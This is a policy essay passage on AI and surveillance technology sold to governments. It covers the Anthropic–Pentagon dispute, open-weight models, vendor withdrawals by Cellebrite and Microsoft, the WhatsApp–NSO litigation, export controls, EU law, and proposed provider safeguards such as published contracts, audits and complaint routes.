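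The Pentagon has a serious argument that a military dependent on a supplier's approval has handed part of its authority to a company whose head, unlike a president, cannot be removed by voters. Even people who backed Anthropic in court accept that the department is entitled to buy elsewhere. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, regrets that protecting privacy has fallen largely to technology companies and blames Congress for not legislating.

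The argument that AI suppliers should defer to elected governments is weaker where the government controls the legislature and undermines the courts. In a hybrid regime, elections do less to stop a ministry from spying on the opposition, and a supplier's restrictions may be among the few limits the ministry cannot change.

The scope of "all lawful uses" depends on local law. If a provider promised a Kenyan ministry "all lawful uses", its contract would allow uses that fall under the country's broad security exemption. A provider's limits are useful only if they prohibit something that local law permits.

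AI model providers that restrict surveillance need to say precisely what they prohibit. The legal commentator Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but complained that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. The term could cover some legal activities, such as filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists. Since the Defense Department had already offered to stay within the law, Anthropic must have meant its limit to rule out some lawful surveillance, but Wittes could not tell which.

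He proposed that the limit should cover only the covert gathering of data in bulk, by any method, and not the analysis of data that the government already holds. This makes some sense for the Pentagon, because other rules govern what it may collect, but such a limit would barely restrict an interior ministry. The governments of Georgia and Uganda already hold large registers, and a language model would mainly help them analyse that data. A limit written for hybrid regimes would have to cover searches of existing records for critics, protesters or their contacts, even if the agency collected the records lawfully.

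Refusing a government such as Uganda's would cost Anthropic little, because that government could not threaten the company's American revenue. But it could block the service, as it has blocked Facebook since 2021, and put pressure on a local reseller, who depends on Ugandan licences and courts. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and any interior minister could say the same.

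### What providers cannot see

How much a provider can do about misuse depends on how the agency reaches its model.

| Route to the model | What the provider sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account on the provider's servers | The requests | Refuse them or close the account |
| A surveillance vendor's product built on the model | The vendor's requests, perhaps not the police force behind them | Cut off the vendor |
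| A separate government version, such as Claude Gov | Nothing directly | Rely on the contract or stop supplying new versions |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Nothing | Rely on the licence, if it restricts use |

The last route costs little. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the code that OpenAI found, can run on a good laptop. Meta's terms prohibited using it for espionage. Some newer models can be used for any purpose, including Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which the company released under a standard open-source licence.

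Larger open-weight models cost more to run. The best of them are some months behind the leading American models, but that gap hardly matters for sorting text messages.

A refusal by OpenAI or Anthropic therefore has most effect on an agency that has no engineers and wants a working tool quickly. Convenience does seem to matter, since the Chinese operators in OpenAI's cases used VPNs to reach ChatGPT even though they were not allowed to use it and had good domestic models. OpenAI could not say why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, which would matter for posing as Americans but much less for reading Luganda.

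The same operators may also be a shrinking source of evidence. OpenAI discovered the first monitoring tool because someone running it on another company's model asked ChatGPT for help with a bug. That person's code already referred to Qwen and a DeepSeek model, and both model families can now handle this kind of debugging. OpenAI also found that a Chinese programme of covert online operations preferred to run Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. If future threat reports contain fewer surveillance cases, the most likely explanation may be that the users have moved to models that the reporting companies cannot monitor.

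*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of refusal. Software on the provider's servers enforces the first kind, which protects only the provider's own service. Training builds the second kind into the model's parameters, so it remains in a downloaded copy until somebody retrains that copy. The appeals court in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear trained refusals, since they are the only limit that could still operate inside a classified network.

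But built-in refusals follow the priorities of whoever trained the model. Liu and colleagues gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign or invented country. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with criticism, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The difference between countries appeared in open-weight models too.

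These requests were for help with political speech and organising, so the results do not measure how readily the models would help monitor people. They do suggest whose interests such refusals are likely to protect. A Ugandan officer using a downloaded Chinese model would be asking about Ugandan politics, a subject on which these models refused less often.

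## Checks on providers from outside

Usage policies and trained refusals depend on whoever created them. People outside a provider can also put pressure on it, or on the government that buys from it. These outside checks can be compared by who can trigger them, whether they need the buying state's own authorities to work, what they catch, and what they have stopped so far.

| Check | Who can set it off | Needs the buying state's authorities? | What it catches | What it has stopped so far |
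|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company withdrawal | In practice, journalists and forensic laboratories | No | Misuse that outsiders have already documented | Updates, new sales and some cloud services |
| Lawsuit in another country | A platform or victim with evidence and a link to that country | No | Attacks that cross the platform or the border | Little that anyone can prove |
| Export controls | The exporting government | No | Mainly spyware, interception and extraction tools | A few vendors' sales |
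| EU AI Act bans | Regulators in EU countries | No | Uses inside the EU | Nothing abroad |
| Due diligence law | Courts in France now, EU regulators from 2029 | No | Poor planning by very large companies | No known sale |
| Adequacy, treaties, loan conditions | The European Commission, treaty partners, lenders | Yes, it works by changing them | Missing laws and weak institutions | No known surveillance programme |
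| Outside evaluators | The AI company, by invitation | No | Mainly how models behave | No known government contract |

### Withdrawals after exposure

Cellebrite cut off some of its Serbian customers ten weeks after Amnesty International showed that police had used its equipment to open activists' phones. In a statement updated in February 2025, Cellebrite (2024) wrote that it had stopped "the use of our products by the relevant customers at this time". It did not name the customers or explain what would end the suspension. Amnesty International asked for a firmer rule barring all exports of surveillance or forensic technology to Serbia until the country had effective, independent oversight. Such a rule would give the government a reason to improve its institutions.

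Cellebrite says it reviews countries every year, using indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and that it has stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. One weakness of this method is that the result can depend on which index the reviewer uses. The Economist Intelligence Unit and V-Dem, for example, rate Serbia differently. Neither index measures whether anyone outside the police can inspect how officers use an extraction tool.

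Cellebrite responded differently to the allegations in Kenya, where it does not appear to have cancelled its contracts. In a letter about the activist Boniface Mwangi's phone, Citizen Lab (2026) asked the company how it would provide redress and whether it would consider watermarking, which would make each customer's tool leave its own mark on a phone so that an investigator could establish which agency had opened it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged abuse of Cellebrite’s forensic extraction technology against Kenyan activist* (2026) asked why the company had investigated the Serbian allegations but not the Kenyan ones, and what evidence would be enough to start an inquiry.

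Cancelling a contract may not disable the equipment. Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it was ending its business in Russia, but its tools could work offline and kept most of their functions when updates stopped. On 17 June, while Russian authorities were holding the activist Andrey Pivovarov, somebody connected his iPhone to Cellebrite equipment, according to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*. A Russian interior ministry document confirms it. Officials searched the phone for political topics and the names of opposition figures, and a court later sentenced Pivovarov to four years in prison.

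Gee (2026), Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, replied in *Response Requested* that any such use was unauthorised and that hardware sold before March 2021 would not work on modern phones. The second point is plausible, because any new phone or security update can defeat an old tool. But it did not help Pivovarov, who had a recent phone and was arrested less than three months after the cancellation. Cellebrite now says it is moving all customers to subscriptions and that devices will stop working when a licence expires. That would make withdrawal much more effective, unless customers can renew through somebody else, as authorities in Hong Kong reportedly did through resellers, who also supplied updates.

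In May 2025 Microsoft announced that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

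Microsoft never read the unit's files, because its privacy commitments forbid that. Reviewers instead examined accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and learned how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, under the same restriction. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft "could not access". IPJC (2026), a social justice organisation, points out in a shareholder proposal that a newspaper found the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights checks did not.

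In June 2026, after finishing its inquiry, Microsoft promised to strengthen the reviews it does before signing contracts with national security customers, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). This is sensible, because a company that will not look at a customer's data later has to ask its questions before it signs.

Both withdrawals depended on someone with a leaked document or a phone laboratory, not on action by a Serbian or Israeli regulator. Amnesty and The Guardian can examine a few cases a year, and a person in rural Uganda whose messages a ministry has analyzed with a language model has no device for them to examine.

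### WhatsApp against NSO Group

Courts can force a company to answer questions that it would ignore in a letter. Meta's WhatsApp sued the spyware maker NSO Group in California in 2019, after NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for, but the federal appeals court rejected this in 2021. RCFP, an American press freedom organisation, explains that under the ruling only bodies meeting the statutory definition of a foreign state can have this immunity. The same rule would apply to any other private surveillance vendor sued in those courts.

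The trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, held NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury later awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages and $444,719 in compensation. In October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*), an amount that one government contract could cover.

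The injunction that came with the award matters more. It forbids NSO to develop or sell any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or to create WhatsApp accounts, without permission, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. NSO had told the judge that such a ban could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. In December the judge refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, for reasons reported in MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). NSO is challenging the findings on liability, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

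In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. A Meta investigator had found malicious links sent to users and 23 new accounts with technical features that the company associated with NSO's testing. He did not disclose how he had made the connection, because WhatsApp feared that NSO would learn how to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request. She held that a single declaration that did not explain the investigator's methods was not "clear and convincing evidence", and that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by withholding the details. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

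In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of Access Now says that forcing platforms to reveal such methods would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. The judge's position is still hard to fault, since punishing a company on evidence nobody could test would endanger other defendants. A neutral expert, bound to secrecy, could examine the methods and report to the judge. WhatsApp would have to trust the expert but would not have to explain its methods to NSO's engineers.

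Spyware victims have a harder time suing than platforms, which have money, logs and their own legal claims. Journalists based in El Salvador sued NSO in San Francisco over Pegasus on their iPhones, but the trial judge dismissed the case because he thought California was an inconvenient place to hear it. In April 2025 the appeals court told him to reconsider, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists’ suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025). In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to a dissident whose phones it had infected. The court had jurisdiction because he was living in Britain. A Kenyan filmmaker whose phone the police had infected in Nairobi would have no such link to Britain.

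Lawsuits like WhatsApp's would rarely help against misuse of an AI model, because the ministry misusing it normally has a paid account and doesn't need to break in. But the model provider can close that account without proving anything in court.

### Export controls

Governments can also stop a sale before it happens. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence to export listed products, including spyware, equipment for intercepting phone calls, and tools that get round a phone's lock to copy its data. Under Article 5, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product if its national licensing authority tells it that the product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it to the authority, which then decides whether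 to require a licence.

Article 5 applies only to products specially designed to monitor people covertly through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, face recognition can qualify, for example when police use it to analyse stored video, but it does not qualify automatically. A general-purpose language model was not specially designed for monitoring, so it is not covered even if a ministry uses it to read intercepted messages, though a police product built on the same model might be.

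The EU rules also depend on governments that may want the sale to go ahead. In 2022 Greece acknowledged that it had licensed the export of Predator, a rival of Pegasus, to Madagascar. German authorities were stricter with the spyware maker FinFisher. They raided its offices in 2020, and the company went bankrupt in 2022. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with having sold spyware to Turkey without a licence about eight years earlier.

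The United States relies more on blacklists. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli firms NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse export licences, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported. A listing restricts what a company may buy from American suppliers, but not what it sells. The Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua have been on the list since 2019, and Dahua still sold face recognition cameras to Georgia in the recent purchases.

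A US blacklisting can change the conduct of a vendor that needs American customers, suppliers or investors. The clearest case is Sandvine, the Canadian company that had sold Pakistan its internet monitoring system. The United States blacklisted it in February 2024 for supplying Egypt. Sandvine changed its leadership, announced that it would leave 56 countries it considered undemocratic, and came off the list that October.

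| Control | Finished surveillance product | Access to a hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list | Covers spyware, interception and phone extraction | Not covered | Not covered if freely published |
| EU Article 5 | Covers products specially designed for covert monitoring, if the licensing authority acts | Does not reach a general-purpose model | Does not reach a general-purpose model |
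| US Entity List | Limits what a listed vendor can buy | Generally not treated as an export | Not covered if freely published |

American regulators have long held that a customer who uses software on somebody else's server has not received an export. Treasury sanctions also prohibit services, but they apply only to the people and companies named. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models and exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A rule of 16 November 2026 covers advanced chips and some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A police force needs very little computing power to sort text messages, so controls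 aimed at large quantities of it are unlikely to affect that work.

Trade policy can delay or loosen these controls. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would not have stopped anyone in Kampala from downloading a DeepSeek model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps a rule that extends the blacklist to listed companies' affiliates on hold until 10 January 2027. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* that in July the United States also cleared the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive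 technology without a licence. Emirati firms are among those competing to supply surveillance systems in Africa.

### What EU law requires of exporters

The EU's AI Act bans several practices that would worry a protester in Tbilisi. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crime and threats to life. It also bans software that infers people's political opinions from their faces or other biometric data, and building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet.

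These bans do not cover products exported for use outside the EU. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, to organisations in the EU that use them, and to foreign ones whose systems produce results that are used in the EU. A French or German company may therefore sell a ministry in Kampala a live face recognition system that police in Paris could use only under the exceptions. Human rights groups asked for a ban on such exports while legislators were negotiating the Act, but legislators did not adopt one. A vendor that ran the system for the ministry from an office in the EU might count as a user there, but no court has ruled on this.

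Human rights due diligence law could in theory reach exports, because it requires companies to look for harm in their business and act on it. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 would have required this of large companies from 2027. In February 2026 the EU narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that turnover in the EU. It also delayed the start to July 2029 and removed the common rules on suing companies for damages.

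Few surveillance vendors are that large. Even the original version would not have covered Cellebrite, which had revenue of about $400 million in 2024. Microsoft is covered, and the largest model providers may be by 2029, but the directive was never well suited to this problem. It covers only a company's own operations, its suppliers, and businesses that distribute, transport or store its products, not what a police force does with those products. It also exempts licensed exports of dual-use goods. A lawyer could argue that a hosted model is covered, because the provider processes the ministry's requests on its own servers as part of its own operations.

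France has had a similar law since 2017. In 2022, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum and the group Data Rights used it to sue the biometrics company IDEMIA in Paris. They argued that its published plan for preventing harm ignored the risks of Huduma Namba, the Kenyan identity scheme for which it had supplied equipment. IDEMIA settled and agreed to improve the plan. Kenyan courts had by then done more to delay the scheme itself, but the Paris case let people in Kenya challenge a supplier that those courts had not examined.

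### Pressure on the authorities

Other checks aim to strengthen oversight in the buying state. The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately, which lets EU companies send data there without extra safeguards. The General Data Protection Regulation requires the Commission to consider whether the country has an independent data protection authority and how much access its security services have to the data.

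An EU adequacy decision is valuable to a country that wants European call centre or software contracts, and Kenya opened talks with the European Commission in May 2024. The Commission could ask Kenya to narrow regulation 54, which treats all police work as national security. By early 2026 it had recognised sixteen countries and territories, none in Africa. But the Commission looks mainly at what happens to data that comes from Europe, so a government could satisfy it with special protection for Europeans, much as the United States did for its own agreement. The Commission is also reluctant to withdraw adequacy status. In January 2024 it confirmed eleven older decisions, including Israel's.

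The standards in Convention 108+ would help Ugandans as well as Europeans, but by the end of 2025 the treaty still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to come into force in the usual way. A committee will be able to assess members' compliance but not fine them. Ratifying the Malabo Convention did not save Niger's data protection authority, so ratification alone is unlikely to protect a commissioner.

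Lenders can withhold money, and they have had some success in getting laws passed. The World Bank and two European lenders approved $430 million for Nigeria's identity system in 2020, and a data protection law was among the reforms they wanted. Nigeria passed its Act in 2023, but the Act lacks much of the independence the regulator needs. Loan conditions would be more useful if lenders named the clauses they required, such as a ban on dismissing the commissioner before the end of the term, and released money only after the first inspection of a police database.

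A determined government can keep a policy even when it loses loans over it, as Uganda did. The World Bank stopped new lending to the country in August 2023 over a law that punishes homosexuality with long prison terms and in some cases death. It resumed lending in June 2025 after agreeing on safeguards for its own projects, and the law is still in force. A government that needs cameras during such a suspension can borrow from a Chinese state bank, whose loan conditions concern which company supplies the equipment.

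The EU granted Georgians visa-free travel in 2017 after reforms that included data protection, and it made Georgia a candidate for membership in 2023. The EU lost this influence over Georgia's government when the government suspended accession talks. The government abolished the data protection authority a year later.

An independent authority in another country may sometimes be able to investigate a provider when the local one cannot. The General Data Protection Regulation places some duties on any company that processes data through an establishment in the EU, even for a foreign customer. If a ministry stores recordings in a Dutch data centre, the Dutch authority can at least question the cloud company. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's authority to investigate Microsoft over the Israeli military's data. Providers that keep their servers in Europe remain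 subject to this oversight, though a ministry can avoid it by choosing servers elsewhere.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside organisations evaluate them from within. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

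It is unclear from the public descriptions whether either arrangement covers government customers. The organisations' specialities suggest that this is not the main purpose, as none of them is known for examining police contracts. METR measures what models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally.

A METR employee with full access at Anthropic could probably read the terms of a government contract, but would have trouble learning how the customer used the model, because Anthropic itself has no direct view of how the Pentagon, for example, uses Claude. The arrangement is also weaker than bank supervision. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

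Still, access of this kind is the best starting point available. Anthropic and OpenAI could widen it to include a list of their government customers, the exceptions granted to each, and the reviews done before signing. Evaluators could then find out whether a company had sold to an interior ministry without asking what it wanted the model for, and they would not need to read anyone's messages.

### What providers could do

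*Anthropic’s line in the sand* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, praises Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms but argues that a chief executive's convictions are no substitute for an institution. It recommends four measures that a model provider selling to governments could adopt: a published human rights policy based on the United Nations' principles for business, due diligence, openness, and remedies for people who suffer harm.

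The provider would vet each government agency before selling to it. It should find out whether the law exempts the agency, whether anybody outside the agency may inspect its records, and whether the agency has obeyed any court rulings against it. Kenya's health ministry might pass easily, while its police, whom the law exempts, would not. The provider could then refuse to let the police search messages or faces, or agree only if an outside inspector could see the logs. Vetting each agency separately also means that a clinic doesn't lose access because of what the security service does.

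**Published contracts.** Each provider would list its government customers, the broad purpose of each contract and any exception to its usage policy. The list would need to include sales through resellers and software firms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that systems spread over many parties make it hard to hold any one of them responsible, and a list of only direct sales would omit such systems. Kenyan journalists could use the list to ask parliament why the police had bought a language model. Governments may insist on secrecy, as they do in many Huawei contracts, and a provider could treat that demand as a reason to refuse the contract.

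**Independent audit.** An auditor would check that the customer kept to the terms. Billing records help, as Microsoft's review showed, but they may not be enough when the service is a language model. Reading a million people's messages with a small model would cost about $82,000 a year, an ordinary bill for a software company, so an auditor who did not know who the customer was would have no reason to investigate further.

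Barez and colleagues propose audit logs that anyone can check without seeing the data. The software would add an entry every time the model ran, with a mathematical proof that the entry was genuine. Nobody could delete an entry without leaving a trace. If the police reported 200 searches under court orders and the log held 40,000, the auditor would know something was wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that today's tools are brittle. They also point out that trade secrecy hinders even well-resourced oversight committees, so a contract should give the auditor access. A log works only where the vendor or provider controls the software, so it would not cover a downloaded model.

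**Complaint routes.** People who believe an agency has used a model against them would have somewhere to complain. Most people targeted would not know which model was used, or that one was used at all, so providers should also accept complaints from journalists, lawyers and laboratories. They should publish how much evidence starts an inquiry and answer within a fixed time. Without such rules, a company's responses can differ from case to case, as Cellebrite's did over Serbia and Kenya. A weak public version already exists in countries that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which must have an office that hears complaints. In 2015 Britain's office criticised the company that sold FinFisher's spyware, in a case about activists from Bahrain, but it had no power to order anything.

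### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a customer turned away by one supplier will find another, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. According to IHRB, OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" of its models by the Pentagon within a day of the ultimatum to Anthropic. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had replaced Sandvine's internet monitoring system with one from the Chinese company Geedge Networks in 2023, before the American blacklist forced Sandvine to change.

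How much a refusal hinders the customer depends on the product. Phone extraction tools need a steady supply of newly discovered flaws, which few companies can provide, so a police force that loses Cellebrite's updates will be locked out of more phones each year. Face recognition has many suppliers, so a refusal mostly adds expense and delay. For reading ordinary text, a refusal stops only the agencies that cannot install an open-weight model. Model providers should therefore focus their vetting on work that open-weight models do badly, such as long investigations by AI agents across many databases, and on setting up and maintaining whole systems.

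The Pentagon case also shows that a replacement supplier can face the same pressure. After protests inside and outside OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added a ban on mass domestic surveillance. IHRB notes that sceptics doubt such clauses would hold in practice. Employees and customers are unlikely to force a similar change on a company in Moscow.

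A second objection concerns sovereignty. A Ugandan minister could fairly ask why a company in San Francisco should decide what the Ugandan police may do, when Ugandan voters never chose it and Western agencies use the same tools. A provider that sold freely to the US government but refused Uganda's would have no good answer. Providers need a rule that applies everywhere, based on whether an independent body can inspect the agency. Under such a rule, some European intelligence services would also face questions, and Hungary's would have failed for years. Declining to sell also does not change the Ugandan government's legal powers. The objection is stronger where a company switches off a system that a hospital or an emergency service depends on, and contracts should state in advance what would lead to suspension and how much notice the customer would get.

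The third objection is that this gives more power to companies that nobody elected. The four measures would reduce that danger if companies carried them out properly, because a provider that publishes its rules, contracts and reasons is easier to criticise than one that decides in private. But the provider would still choose its auditor, write its rules and decide whether to follow a recommendation. Laws in the provider's home country could take those choices away, as banking law does for banks. The EU has just narrowed the law that came closest to doing this, and the American government tried to punish a company for keeping a limit on surveillance.
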